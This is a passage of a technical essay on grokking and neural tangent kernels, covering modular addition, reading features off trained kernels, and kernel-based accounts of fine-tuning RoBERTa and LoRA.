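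The known solution places the numbers around a circle. For a whole number k, called the frequency, it represents a by the cosine and sine of the angle θa, where θ = 2πk/p. These are Fourier features. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, which a network can do by multiplying features:

cos(θa) cos(θb) − sin(θa) sin(θb) = cos(θ(a + b)).

The network scores each candidate answer c by adding up cos(θ(a + b − c)) over the frequencies it uses. All the cosines equal 1 when c is correct. With p = 29 and only the frequency k = 1, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.98. Adding k = 12 widens the gap, because the correct answer then scores 2 and the best wrong answer about 1.38.

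*Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) studies a network with one hidden layer whose units square their input, and gives explicit weights that solve the task. Squaring helps because the square of cos(θa) + cos(θb) contains the product 2 cos(θa) cos(θb), which equals cos(θ(a + b)) + cos(θ(a − b)). The hidden layer produces features of both the sum and the difference, and the output layer has to cancel those of the difference. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) notes that Fourier features like these also appear in large pretrained language models doing arithmetic.

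Networks often reach this solution late in training. Power and colleagues reported in 2022 that a network could answer every training question correctly while failing on the test questions, then reach nearly perfect test accuracy thousands of steps later. They called this grokking. Anyone who tested the network before its test accuracy rose would conclude that it had only memorized the training answers.

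### From a fixed kernel to learned features

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues proposed in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) that the network memorizes in the lazy regime. It first fits the training data with the features it had at initialization, much as kernel regression with the initial tangent kernel would. These features suit the task badly, so test error stays high until they change.

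Their main experiment used a simpler task than modular addition. The target was y(x) = ½(β·x)², where β is a fixed direction in a space of D dimensions, and the network was

f(x) = (α/N) Σᵢ φ(wᵢ·x), with φ(h) = h + (ε/2)h²,

where N is the number of hidden units. The initial kernel responds mostly to linear functions of x, but the target is purely quadratic. Regression with that kernel needs on the order of D² examples, whereas a network that can turn its weights towards β needs on the order of D. With a number of examples in between, only a network that learns features can succeed. The network first put weight on linear terms, which made the test error rise. After 1,000 to 2,000 epochs its weights began to align with β, and the test error fell.

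The account predicts the effects of changing α and ε. The constant α scales the output, which is how Chizat and colleagues made training lazy. As predicted, a larger α lengthened the delay and a small enough α removed it. The constant ε sets how strongly the initial kernel responds to quadratic functions. Lowering ε also lengthened the delay, but it reduced the final test error because a network with poorer initial features had to learn better ones.

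Kumar and colleagues also induced grokking by choosing the labels. When they used the leading eigenvector of the initial kernel as labels, the network generalized at once. It grokked on the 70th eigenvector and never generalized on the 100th. The amount of data has a similar effect. With too little data the network cannot generalize at all, and with enough the test error falls together with the training error.

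Earlier explanations of grokking relied on weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Kumar and colleagues trained a network with 100 hidden units on addition modulo 23 without weight decay, and it grokked while its weights grew. Lowering α also removed the delay in a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition. These experiments show that laziness can control the delay, but not that the kernel stays constant while a typical network memorizes.

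Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, measured how the tangent kernel changed as two-layer networks learned modular addition. It hardly changed until the networks had fitted their training data, then changed drastically. The paper plots the absolute change in the kernel, which would also rise if the kernel grew without changing shape.

They also proved why the early phase generalizes so badly. Before training, the network treats all numbers alike, so its kernel is no better suited to the true addition table than to a table with the numbers shuffled. A kernel method trained on n examples can only combine n functions, and the kernel determines those functions without using the answers. If n is too small, these functions cannot fit all the shuffled tables well. For kernels with this symmetry, the method therefore needs at least a constant fraction of all possible examples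 to generalize, however large p is. Kernel regression can still fit the training examples perfectly, so it produces the same combination of memorization and poor generalization as the plateau.

A network that learns features needs a much smaller share of the possible examples. Mohamadi and colleagues proved that two-layer networks that fit the training data with no large weights generalize from a share that shrinks roughly like 1/p in a regression version of the task, and like 1/p^(1/3) in the classification version. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) point out in *To Grok Grokking* that the proof does not establish that ordinary gradient descent always finds such weights.

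### Grokking without feature learning

Xu and colleagues raise a more serious difficulty for the lazy-to-feature-learning account. They prove that grokking occurs in ridge regression, a linear model with fixed features and weight decay. When the model has more weights than training examples, changing the weights along some directions affects test outputs but not training outputs. The random initial weights along those directions add noise to the test predictions, and only weight decay removes it, because fitting the training data doesn't change those components. Each step of size η with weight decay λ multiplies them by (1 − ηλ), so shrinking them a hundredfold takes about 4.6/(ηλ) steps. If ηλ is 0.0001, that is about 46,000 steps, long after the model has fitted its training data.

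Levi, Beck and Bar-Sinai found delayed generalization in linear models in *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (2023), so a late rise in test accuracy does not prove that a network has learned features. Mallinar and colleagues showed grokking on modular arithmetic without a neural network in *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024), although their method does relearn its features during training.

The ridge regression result has limits, because fixed features do not automatically produce grokking, even on modular arithmetic. Kam, Bessafi and Cadet (2026), in *Structured Features Overfit Where Random Features Grok*, trained a linear model on fixed Fourier features to compute a − b mod 97. With 1,089 active features, it generalized perfectly and without the delay characteristic of grokking. With 4,225, held-out accuracy peaked at 18.5%, and longer training could not have helped because the regularized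 solution itself was wrong. They used only one value of weight decay, and they expect the delay to return as that value approaches zero.

Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, propose a reason why the kernel should keep changing after the network has fitted the data. With squared loss, weight decay prevents a perfect fit. For a one-hidden-layer ReLU network without biases, and a kernel that is roughly constant during the initial fit, the fraction of the target left unfitted along a kernel eigenvector is

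2λ/(Λ + 2λ),

where Λ is the eigenvalue and λ is the suitably normalized weight decay. If λ is 0.01, about 2% remains where Λ = 1 and half remains where Λ = 0.02. The network can already answer every training question correctly with such errors left over. They continue to push on the weights, and this can strengthen the kernel in the directions where it was weak.

The theory predicts a delay proportional to 1/(ηλ), where η is the step size and λ is the weight decay. Pracher and colleagues trained 7,560 small networks on addition modulo 23 with different values of both, and the delays followed this rule. The delays in 1,890 one-layer transformers did too. But the researchers acknowledge that ridge regression also follows the rule, so the timing doesn't show which explanation is correct.

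Their kernel measurements are better evidence. In a network trained on addition modulo 97, a periodic pattern in the kernel strengthened between updates 3,000 and 20,000, even though training accuracy was already at its maximum for much of that time. They had normalized the kernel, so its overall growth cannot explain this. The theoretical argument that leftover error makes the kernel grow is weaker. It treats one Fourier direction at a time and assumes, without proof, that correcting an output along that direction strengthens the kernel there. Weight decay also cannot be the only driver, given the networks that Kumar and colleagues trained without it.

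For modular addition, I would put more weight on the account in which the network moves from lazy training to feature learning than on one that relies on fixed features alone, because the kernel changes late in training and the final network contains Fourier features.

 

### Reading features off the final kernel

If training encodes features in the kernel, it may be possible to recover them from it. Jennifer Lin proposed a way to do this in *Finding Features in Neural Networks with the Empirical NTK* (October 2025).

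1. Train the network and keep its final weights.
2. Compute the empirical tangent kernel at those weights, for every pair of inputs and every output.
3. Reduce the kernel to one number for each pair of inputs, for instance by averaging over the outputs. For p = 29 this gives a matrix with 841 rows and columns.
4. Find the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector assigns a number to every input. A sharp drop in the sorted eigenvalues suggests where to stop.
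5. Write each known feature in the same form, such as the value of cos(θa) on all 841 inputs, and measure how much of it lies in the space that the top eigenvectors span.

The motivation is a conjecture that kernel regression with the final kernel in place of the initial one can approximate a trained network outside the lazy regime. Lin notes that this holds in some cases, but that nobody knows in general when. The comparison in step 5 doesn't test the conjecture, since the eigenvectors could match the features even if regression reproduced the network's outputs poorly.

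Lin first applied the method to Gromov's type of network, with 512 hidden units and p = 29. The final kernel had two groups of 56 large eigenvalues, each ending in a sharp drop. The eigenvectors in the upper group matched the Fourier features of a and of b separately, and those in the lower group matched the features of a + b and a − b. Lin later extended the work to a one-layer transformer. The table gives the overlap with the matching features and, as a baseline, the overlap for random vectors.

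| Network and part of the kernel | Matching features | Overlap | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squaring network, upper group | a and b separately | 27.5 of 28 | 1.8 |
| Squaring network, lower group | a + b and a − b | 26.5 of 28 | 1.8 |
| Transformer, attention weights | a and b, two frequencies | 3.86 of 4 | 0.16 |
| Transformer, final output matrix | a + b, two frequencies | 3.97 of 4 | 0.14 |

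The upper group existed before training. Two inputs have a nonzero kernel value in the first layer only if they share a or share b, and this pattern stays the same when all the numbers shift around the circle. Matrices with this symmetry have Fourier waves as eigenvectors, so the upper group reflects how the inputs are encoded.

The lower group is the learned part, and it appeared when the network grokked, around epoch 90. Its alignment with the sum and difference features rose gradually before and after that point, and fastest near the onset of grokking. The kernel changed less suddenly than the test accuracy did. *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) reports a similar build-up in the internal representations of networks that were nudged towards the right structure. Their representations of held-out inputs began to group by answer thousands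 of epochs before accuracy jumped.

A near-perfect match with the complete set of Fourier features shows that the kernel responds to the sum a + b, but not that it uses sines and cosines rather than some other description of the sum. This is because, for p = 29, the 28 sines and cosines of a + b can reproduce any function of a + b mod 29 that averages to zero. Within each group the eigenvalues are nearly equal, so the individual eigenvectors are arbitrary mixtures, and Lin had to sort them by smoothness to recover single frequencies.

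The transformer is a better test because it uses only a few frequencies, which vary with the random seed and were 1 and 12 in the run shown in the table. Lin computed a separate kernel for each weight matrix, since their sizes differed by orders of magnitude. The leading eigenvectors matched those two frequencies, but the match was looser in other runs. Two networks that each used four frequencies had reached 96.9% and 67.0% test accuracy when training stopped. For the attention and hidden-layer weights, the overlaps were 6.7 to 7.3 out of 8 in the more accurate network and 5.0 to 5.5 in the other.

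The eigenvalues did not consistently drop sharply across these runs, so Lin used the known number of frequencies to decide how many eigenvectors to examine. Someone studying an unfamiliar network would not have that number. Random vectors are also an easy baseline to beat. For the final output matrix, the kernel value of two inputs is the inner product of the activations that enter that matrix. The kernel's top eigenvectors are essentially what principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for finding the directions of greatest variation, would find in those activations without any gradients.

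### A language model without an answer key

Lin did use PCA as the baseline for Gemma-3-270M, a pretrained Google language model with 270 million parameters. Each input was a passage leading up to a word in TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. No one knows the model's true features, so Lin compared the eigenvectors with grammatical labels, such as noun, plural or past tense, that a language-processing program had assigned to the next word.

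The score was the probability that an eigenvector or PCA direction ranks a random passage with the label above a random passage without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For each label, Lin took the best eigenvector and the best PCA direction from equally large sets of candidates. In three repeat runs with fresh samples of passages, the kernel scored higher in 36 of 41 comparisons, by about 0.03 on average. In one run, the kernel scored 0.98 for infinitive verbs and PCA scored 0.89, while their scores for punctuation were nearly equal. Picking the best of many candidates inflates both scores, so the difference between them is more informative than either score alone.

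Some eigenvectors were easy to interpret. For one of them, the 20 highest-scoring passages all stopped just before an infinitive, as in "Max started to".

This is evidence that the kernel of a real language model contains grammatical information, in a form slightly easier to find than in the activations, but not that the model uses these directions to choose its next word. The kernel comes from gradients of the model's predictions, so passages that call for similar words could have similar gradients whatever the model does internally. To show that the model uses such a direction, one would have to change the model along it and check that its grammar changes as predicted. Even then, people chose the grammatical labels in advance, so a good match with them is little evidence about features that people have no name for.

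### Can a fixed kernel explain what networks learn?

Users of LessWrong, a discussion forum, were debating whether tangent kernels help with interpretability years before Lin's work. *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can’t Learn Features*, a post from 2021 or shortly before, argues that tangent kernels leave out the most important part of deep learning. The post draws on Yang and Hu's result that hidden units do not change in the fixed-kernel limit, so a unit that detects cars would have to exist at random initialization, which is extremely unlikely.

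The same limit nearly rules out transfer between tasks, because earlier training only changes the function from which later training starts. If both tasks involve eyes, the earlier training helps only if eyes relate to the output in the same way in both. Where it does help, reversing the sign of the new target would make it harmful.

One commenter found it more plausible that people were misreading the theorem. The commenter argued that kernel models performed about as well as networks on many tasks, and that combinations of hidden units might change even if single units did not. The post's defender conceded that some combinations change and that a fixed kernel allows a minimal kind of transfer. An experiment comparing networks with their own initial kernels shifted the commenter's view. The gap in accuracy was 0.5 points on handwritten digits, 13 on CIFAR and 18 on a subset of ImageNet,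 a large photograph collection.

In another LessWrong discussion, a participant argued that people had neglected the tangent kernel, while accepting that it could not be the final theory. The eigenvectors of a transformer's kernel should indicate which functions the architecture learns easily, the participant said, but hardly anyone had computed them. The kernel could also serve as a baseline without feature learning, because the examples that a network gets right and its kernel gets wrong may be the ones that require several learned parts to work together. A sceptic asked whether tangent kernels had ever explained why a language model can do one real task and not another. The participant knew of no such case, but said this was also true of most interpretability research.

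The results on modular addition partly support both positions. The symmetry of the initial kernel explains why these networks memorize first, the kind of explanation the kernel's defenders had hoped for. But that kernel lacks the group of features for a + b, so the network has to learn them.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from using one name for two kernels. The argument about missing features concerns the kernel at random initialization. Lin analyses the kernel at the end of training, which can contain features that the initial one lacks. The same distinction applies in the forum thread, where the commenter cited a study as evidence that tangent kernels can transfer. That study computed the kernel after ordinary training, so the kernel already contained learned features.

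However, a final kernel that fits the trained network does not by itself explain how training produced the network's features. Mohamadi and colleagues point out that any learning algorithm counts as a kernel method if the kernel may depend on the training data, since one can define K(x, x′) as the product of the trained model's outputs on x and x′.

Near the end of the thread, someone asked whether a linear approximation around the pretrained network could model fine-tuning, and another participant agreed that it could. The kernel at pretrained weights already reflects what the network learned in pretraining, so the objection about random initialization does not apply, though fine-tuning may still change that kernel.

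## Fine-tuning RoBERTa, a small language model

Whether a model linearized around the pretrained weights can describe fine-tuning depends on how much fine-tuning changes the model's features. Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022) reported an encouraging result on several image tasks, where regression with the tangent kernel at pretrained weights came within 6 percentage points of actual fine-tuning. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test on a language model and also checked whether the fine-tuning runs were lazy.

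Their model, RoBERTa-base, has 125 million weights. In pretraining, it learned to fill in hidden words in a text using the words on both sides. It is tiny by current standards, but computing the kernel still requires a lot of computation. They wanted to explain, among other things, why a model with so many weights can learn from a few dozen examples without overfitting. If fine-tuning amounts to kernel regression, they can use existing kernel theory to address that question.

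### Fill-in-the-blank fine-tuning

The standard way to turn such a model into a classifier is to add a new output layer and train all the weights together. Prompt-based fine-tuning instead adds no new weights. It classifies a sentence from a film review by appending "It was ___." and comparing the model's scores for "great" and "terrible" in the blank. Training raises the score of the correct word.

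The prompt makes the task resemble pretraining, so the model starts out fairly good at it. On SST-2, a set of film review sentences labelled positive or negative, RoBERTa-base classifies 79.0% correctly with this prompt before fine-tuning. By the criterion of Chizat and colleagues, a run that starts close to its targets is more likely to be lazy. A new output layer, by contrast, starts with no information about the task unless it is trained separately first.

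### A kernel for Adam

The tangent kernel describes plain gradient descent, in which each weight moves in proportion to its gradient. Language models are usually trained with Adam, which divides each weight's step by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients. Early in training, if the steps are small, the gradients hardly change between steps, so the division cancels their size and leaves only their sign. Every weight then moves by the same amount, up or down. This simplified algorithm is called SignGD.

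Malladi and colleagues derived the matching kernel. Let χ be the rate at which the loss on a training example x′ changes with the model's output. If the run is lazy and each step uses one example, then

Δf(x) ≈ −η sign(χ) K_sign(x, x′), where K_sign(x, x′) = ∇f(x; w₀)·sign(∇f(x′; w₀)).

Suppose the gradient is (2, 0.1) on x and (0.1, 2) on x′. The ordinary kernel is 4.01 for x with itself and 0.4 for x with x′, so training on x′ affects x only a tenth as much as training on x does. The sign-based kernel is 2.1 in both cases, so the two examples affect x equally, because taking signs hides which weights matter most for x′. It also removes the size of χ, so a step is equally large whether the model has an example almost right or badly wrong.

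This kernel is generally not symmetric, which makes the regression harder to solve, so they also tested a symmetric version that takes the signs of both gradients. SignGD was a reasonable substitute for Adam. With 16 training examples per class, it reached 87.6% on SST-2, compared with Adam's 88.3%, and 85.4% on TREC, a question-classification task, against Adam's 79.6%. The approximation is meant only for early training. Littwin and Yang found in 2023 that no kernel describes Adam in general when batches are large.

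### Why a good starting point could make training lazy

Malladi and colleagues say a run shows "kernel behavior" if each step changes the outputs as the first-order expansion predicts and the gradients stay close to their values before fine-tuning. Together, these properties make up the fixed-kernel claim.

They proved that prompt-based fine-tuning has both properties in the infinite-width limit if the task is "natural" for the pretrained model. A task is natural if χ, measured before fine-tuning, goes to zero on every example as the pretrained model gets wider. With two classes and the usual cross-entropy loss, the size of χ is the probability that the model assigns to the wrong answer. An infinitely wide pretrained model would therefore have to solve the prompted task perfectly without fine-tuning.

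A linear network with three layers shows why this helps. Let f(x) = v·(WUx), where v is a fixed vector and training changes the matrices W and U. One step changes the output by

v·(ΔW U x) + v·(W ΔU x) + v·(ΔW ΔU x).

The tangent kernel predicts the first two terms, and the last term is the error. Both ΔW and ΔU are proportional to χ, so if χ is ten times smaller, the predicted change is ten times smaller but the error is a hundred times smaller. A similar product caused the error in the worked example with three weights. During pretraining χ is not small, so the same network can learn features then and still be lazy when fine-tuned.

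SignGD's steps don't shrink when χ does, so for SignGD the theorem also assumes that the fine-tuning step size is smaller than the pretraining step size in proportion to χ.

The condition about width is hard to test because few published models differ only in width. Malladi and colleagues compared RoBERTa-base with RoBERTa-large, which is wider but also deeper. Across nine tasks, the average χ was lower for RoBERTa-large on four, higher on three and the same on two. On SST-2 it was 0.32 for both models. The theorem describes a possible mechanism, but these measurements give little reason to think that RoBERTa-base is close to the limit where the theorem applies.

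Sun and Raskutti (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization*, dropped this condition. For a transformer fine-tuned on a regression task, they bound the error of the linearization around the pretrained weights by roughly 1/√d, where d is the embedding dimension, the length of the vectors that represent each word. They assume instead that pretraining began from random Gaussian weights, that the fine-tuning step size shrinks like 1/d, and that the attention scores are scaled differently from usual. But Malladi and colleagues say that without their condition, a network that learned features in pretraining will not show kernel behavior in fine-tuning. The two theorems therefore seem to describe different kinds of wide network. Neither gives a numerical error for a model of RoBERTa's size, so the error has to be measured.

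### Fourteen tasks

The experiments covered 14 classification tasks, eight on single sentences and six on sentence pairs. For each task, Malladi and colleagues drew five random training sets with 16 examples per class and five with 64. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on each set, and separately fitted a kernel model using the tangent kernel at the pretrained weights. The kernel model could add the pretrained model's outputs to its prediction, and they tuned its settings on held-out examples.

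By the paper's criteria, the kernel model consistently solved 12 of the 14 tasks about as well as fine-tuning did, and in 8 of those 12, fine-tuning itself showed kernel behavior. The table gives test accuracy in percent for some of the tasks, with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The columns for 512 examples per class come from a smaller experiment with three training sets per task.

| Task | Fine-tuned, 16 per class | Kernel, 16 per class | Fine-tuned, 512 per class | Kernel, 512 per class |
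|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2: is a film review positive? | 89.0 | 88.3 | 92.0 | 91.0 |
| CR: is a product review positive? | 93.3 | 93.2 | 94.3 | 94.4 |
| RTE: does one sentence follow from another? | 60.0 | 60.0 | 76.3 | 74.2 |
| QNLI: does a sentence answer a question? | 62.1 | 60.1 | 81.9 | 76.1 |
| MNLI: does a sentence follow, contradict or neither? | 59.2 | 53.0 | 78.4 | 67.4 |
| TREC: which of six types is a question? | 80.3 | 56.0 | 97.2 | 88.2 |

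On SST-2, the kernel model is within a point of fine-tuning at both training-set sizes. On TREC, it is 24 points behind with 16 examples per class. More data narrows the gap on TREC but widens it on MNLI, from 6 points to 11, and on QNLI, from 2 to almost 6. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues saw a similar trend with image classifiers. A close match on 32 examples is therefore weak evidence that the kernel model would match fine-tuning on thousands.

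Malladi and colleagues attribute the failures to poor prompts. The TREC prompt is only a blank and a colon before the question, which gives the model very little information about what to put in the blank. For MNLI, putting "Maybe" between two sentences often produces ungrammatical text. Their experiments with other prompts support this explanation. When they removed "It was" from the SST-2 prompt and left only the blank, fine-tuning still reached 88.1%, but the kernel model fell to 78.3%. Without a prompt, using a new output layer trained beforehand, fine-tuning reached 79.7% and the kernel model 62.3%.

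In the first comparison, two runs had almost the same accuracy, 89.0% and 88.1%, but the kernel's performance differed by ten points between them. Someone inspecting a fine-tuned model therefore can't tell from its accuracy whether a linearization describes it.

Prompt quality doesn't explain all of these results, though. Before fine-tuning, RoBERTa-base gets 48.1% on MNLI, well above the 33% expected from guessing, but the kernel does poorly. On RTE it gets 53.1%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and the kernel matches fine-tuning. If starting close to the answer were the main cause of lazy training, the kernel should match fine-tuning on MNLI and fall short on RTE. Malladi and colleagues acknowledge that the results on this group of tasks, which ask how two sentences relate, remain unexplained.

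### What counted as kernel behavior

The definition of kernel behavior gives no numerical thresholds, so Malladi and colleagues chose three by hand. They urge readers to look at the underlying data, which is worth doing because all three thresholds are easy to meet.

The kernel counted as solving a task if it reached 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance. On the product reviews in CR, fine-tuning reached 93.3%, so the threshold was about 84%. The pretrained model would have passed before any fine-tuning, with a score of 86.2%. The kernel scored 93.2%, and this near match with fine-tuning is much more convincing than passing the threshold.

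A run had the linearization property if the post-hoc linearization recovered at least half of the accuracy gain from fine-tuning. The next table gives average accuracies for fine-tuning with Adam on 64 examples per class, and the last column is calculated from these averages.

| Task | Before fine-tuning | Post-hoc linearization | Fine-tuned | Share of improvement recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
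| SST-2 | 79.0 | 88.6 | 89.3 | 93% |
| CR | 86.2 | 94.0 | 93.7 | 104% |
| SST-5: film reviews on a five-point scale | 32.6 | 42.9 | 48.5 | 65% |
| QNLI | 51.2 | 60.4 | 74.2 | 40% |
| MNLI | 48.1 | 55.1 | 67.9 | 35% |

The threshold hardly matters for SST-2 and CR. But SST-5 counts as linear on average even though the linearization leaves out a third of the improvement. That could be acceptable for a rough account of why fine-tuning works, but not for explaining a particular answer, which could be part of the improvement left out.

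Accuracy is also an indirect measure of the output gap. If the fine-tuned model scores "great" 4 points above "terrible" and the linearization scores it only 0.5 points above, both give the same answer, so the difference does not affect accuracy. Even the 93% for SST-2 does not show that the linearization reproduces the model's scores.

The third threshold allowed the kernel's entries to change by up to 200% on average during fine-tuning. A kernel whose entries all tripled would be at this limit, and one whose entries all fell to zero would pass. On SST-2, the average change with SGD was 39% with 16 examples per class and 66% with 64. These changes are moderate, but calling the kernel "fixed" somewhat overstates its stability. TREC failed with changes of 287% and 963%, but passed with the symmetric sign-based kernel, at 133% and 138%. That kernel ignores the size of the gradients, so it doesn't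 measure their growth.

AG News, a task of sorting news articles into four topics, shows most clearly why these measurements have to be separate. With 64 examples per class, the two sign-based kernels reached 85.9% and 86.2% accuracy, close to Adam's 86.8%. But the post-hoc linearization failed the test for Adam, so the model Adam produced was not lazy, even though a lazy model could have done nearly as well.

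Malladi and colleagues suggest that the step size is responsible. They chose the one that gave the best accuracy on held-out examples, and it was probably too large for the run to stay lazy. A much smaller step size might have solved the task lazily. This explanation is plausible, but they did not report a run with a smaller step size that would confirm it. Either way, someone who used the kernel to explain the AG News classifier would be explaining a different model with similar accuracy.

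### Does LoRA preserve the kernel?

LoRA freezes a weight matrix W and trains a low-rank addition BA, where A has only k rows and B has k columns. Usually A starts with random entries and B starts at zero. LoRA trains far fewer weights than full fine-tuning and often works about as well. Malladi and colleagues offer an explanation based on the kernel.

Consider one layer that receives the activations x on one input and x′ on another. Let g and g′ be the gradients of the network's output with respect to the layer's output. In full fine-tuning, the layer contributes (g·g′)(x·x′) to the tangent kernel. With LoRA, the gradient for A is zero at the start because B is zero, and the gradient for B involves Ax where the full gradient involves x. The contribution becomes

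(g·g′)(Ax·Ax′).

The only difference is that a random matrix has compressed x and x′ to k numbers each. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a random compression with the right scaling approximately preserves inner products if k is large enough. The LoRA kernel is then close to the full kernel, and if both runs are lazy, they should produce similar models.

"Large enough" turns out to be demanding. The theorem bounds the probability that some kernel entry for N training examples is off by more than a fraction ε of the largest possible entry:

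probability ≤ 4N² exp(−(ε² − ε³)k/4).

The experiments used rank k = 8, where the right-hand side is above 1 for every ε and any number of examples, so the bound for a single layer guarantees nothing. With 32 examples and ε = 0.5, the rank must be about 360, nearly half the width of RoBERTa-base, before the right-hand side falls below 5%. Errors from different layers can partly cancel, so the full kernel may be better preserved than the single-layer bound suggests.

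The measured accuracies support the idea. With 64 examples per class, the full and LoRA kernels both scored 89.2% on SST-2, while full fine-tuning scored 89.7% and LoRA fine-tuning scored 90.0%. The kernels differed more on RTE, where the full kernel scored 66.5% and the LoRA kernel 63.5%.

The explanation also depends on full fine-tuning being lazy. Malladi and colleagues consider the theorem meaningful only for prompt-based fine-tuning with SGD, whereas people mostly run LoRA with Adam. The proof does not carry over directly to Adam, because taking signs after a random compression differs from compressing the signs. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (Zheng and Proutiere, 2026) reports that LoRA often converges more slowly than full fine-tuning and ends with worse performance. Its analysis shows that such differences can arise even when both models are exactly linear in their weights, because LoRA's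 starting matrices restrict which output changes it can make. A gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning is therefore evidence against the two kernels being interchangeable at the ranks people use, but it does not prove feature learning.

### Holding the weights near their starting point

If ordinary fine-tuning is only sometimes lazy, one could try to make it lazy. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, did this by adding a penalty to the loss,

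(λ/2)‖w − w₀‖²,

which pulls the weights back towards their pretrained values w₀. The constant λ sets its strength. In their experiments the penalty is selective: it acts only when moving back towards w₀ would also lower the loss, so that it doesn't work against the fit to the training data.

They proved that with a constant penalty the weights stay within a fixed distance of w₀ however long training lasts, and that this distance is at most proportional to 1/λ. From this they derived a bound on how far the outputs of the network and its linearized model can drift apart on the training set by time t:

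distance ≤ 2L²E (4ME/λ + 1) (t − (1 − e^(−λt))/λ).

Here E is the size of the initial errors, L limits how fast the outputs change with the weights, and M limits how fast the gradients change. A larger λ shrinks the term with M, which represents the curvature that a linearization ignores. The "+1" doesn't shrink, so as λ grows without limit, the bound approaches 2L²Et rather than zero, and this limit grows with time.

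The reason is that the proof compares a network that has the penalty with a linearized model that doesn't. For example, the single-weight model f = w is exactly linear, so its linearization is perfect. If w starts at 0 and is trained toward a target of 1 with squared loss, it ends at 1 without a penalty and at 2/(2 + λ) with a constant penalty λ. The distance between these endpoints is 0 for λ = 0, 0.5 for λ = 2 and 0.96 for λ = 50, so it grows with the penalty even though the model has no nonlinearity.

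The theorem's bound is also loose. Neither model's training error exceeds E, so their outputs differ by at most 2E, but the bound is larger than 2E once t exceeds 1/L² + 1/λ. With a strong penalty, this happens at about t = 1/L², when the linearized model may have fitted only the easiest patterns in the data.

The experiments are more informative. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with LoRA at rank 8 on SST-2 and on CoLA, which involves judging whether a sentence is grammatical. They compared each fine-tuned model with its linearized model using the distance between their outputs and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how different two sets of predicted probabilities are. These are the results for SST-2.

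| Penalty λ | Distance from pretrained weights | Distance between outputs | KL divergence | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.519 | 2.791 | 0.540 | 91.6 |
| 0.1 | 1.589 | 3.397 | 0.578 | 92.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.700 | 3.331 | 0.560 | 93.0 |
| 1 | 0.520 | 3.217 | 0.545 | 92.8 |
| 2 | 0.424 | 2.957 | 0.517 | 92.4 |
| 5 | 0.369 | 2.635 | 0.476 | 91.5 |
| 10 | 0.336 | 2.303 | 0.433 | 91.2 |
| 50 | 0.292 | 1.712 | 0.320 | 89.3 |

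The penalty keeps the weights closer to their starting point. At λ = 0.5 it cut the distance they moved by 72%, but it left the outputs further from the linearized model than no penalty did. The outputs only came closer than in the unpenalized run at λ = 5. On CoLA, the distance between outputs fell from 1.47 without a penalty to 1.06 at λ = 50, again unevenly, with 1.25 at λ = 2 and 1.39 at λ = 5. The distance the weights have moved is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the linearization error directly.

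At λ = 50, the divergence on SST-2 was 41% lower than without a penalty, but accuracy fell by 2.3 points. On CoLA, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 74.6%. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues therefore recommend weaker penalties. Accuracy hardly changed up to λ = 10, but at λ = 10 the divergence on SST-2 had fallen by only a fifth.

The remaining divergence is also substantial. If 0.320 is an average per example in natural logarithms, it corresponds to the fine-tuned model giving an answer 90% probability and the linearized model giving it 53%. The unpenalized figure of 0.540 would correspond to 90% and about 40%, so the two models would disagree about the answer. Even with the strongest penalty, the linearized model is only a rough guide to individual predictions.

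### Predicting accuracy from the kernel

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also used the kernel to predict how well fine-tuning would go before running it. Their predictor is the condition number, the ratio of the kernel's largest eigenvalue to its smallest, after adding a small constant σ to both. A large value means the model would fit some patterns in the data far more slowly than others. They computed it from only 32 training examples, which took 33 seconds for CoLA, while fine-tuning took 187 seconds. For the much larger Yelp dataset of business reviews, computing it took about 4 minutes and fine-tuning took almost 13 hours.

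When they trained the same three layers on four datasets, a higher condition number went with lower accuracy every time.

| Dataset | Condition number | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 2,320 | 73.3 |
| SST-2 | 451 | 83.6 |
| Yelp | 39 | 88.2 |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 9.6 | 89.5 |

Four datasets can be ordered in 24 ways, so a perfect match would happen by chance about 4% of the time. That would be decent evidence if it were the only test, but other tests fit the pattern less well. With a different choice of layers, Yelp had both a lower condition number and a lower accuracy than IMDb. GPT-2 followed the pattern on three datasets. OPT-125M, another small language model, did not quite follow it on four. IMDb had the lowest condition number (210) but an accuracy of only 70.0%, while Yelp had a condition number of 310 and an accuracy of 82.1%. All these tests used the same few datasets,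 which differ in many ways besides their kernels. For example, judging grammar may simply be harder than judging whether a review is positive.

The condition number was little help in deciding which layers to train on a given dataset, which a developer would more often want to know. On Yelp it ranged from 39 to 4,167 depending on the layers, while accuracy stayed between 88.20% and 88.24%. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues say that σ should change with the number and type of trained weights, but that their comparison kept it fixed. They found that the kernel's largest eigenvalue identified the layer combinations with the lowest training loss on CoLA and SST-2.

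The theory gives less support than it seems to for expecting worse results from a badly conditioned kernel. It bounds the linear model's training error from below and above. In practice the smallest eigenvalue was almost always close to zero, which made the upper bound nearly useless and meant that the condition number varied with the largest eigenvalue. The lower bound therefore falls as the condition number rises, so it doesn't support that expectation.

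### How much linearization explains

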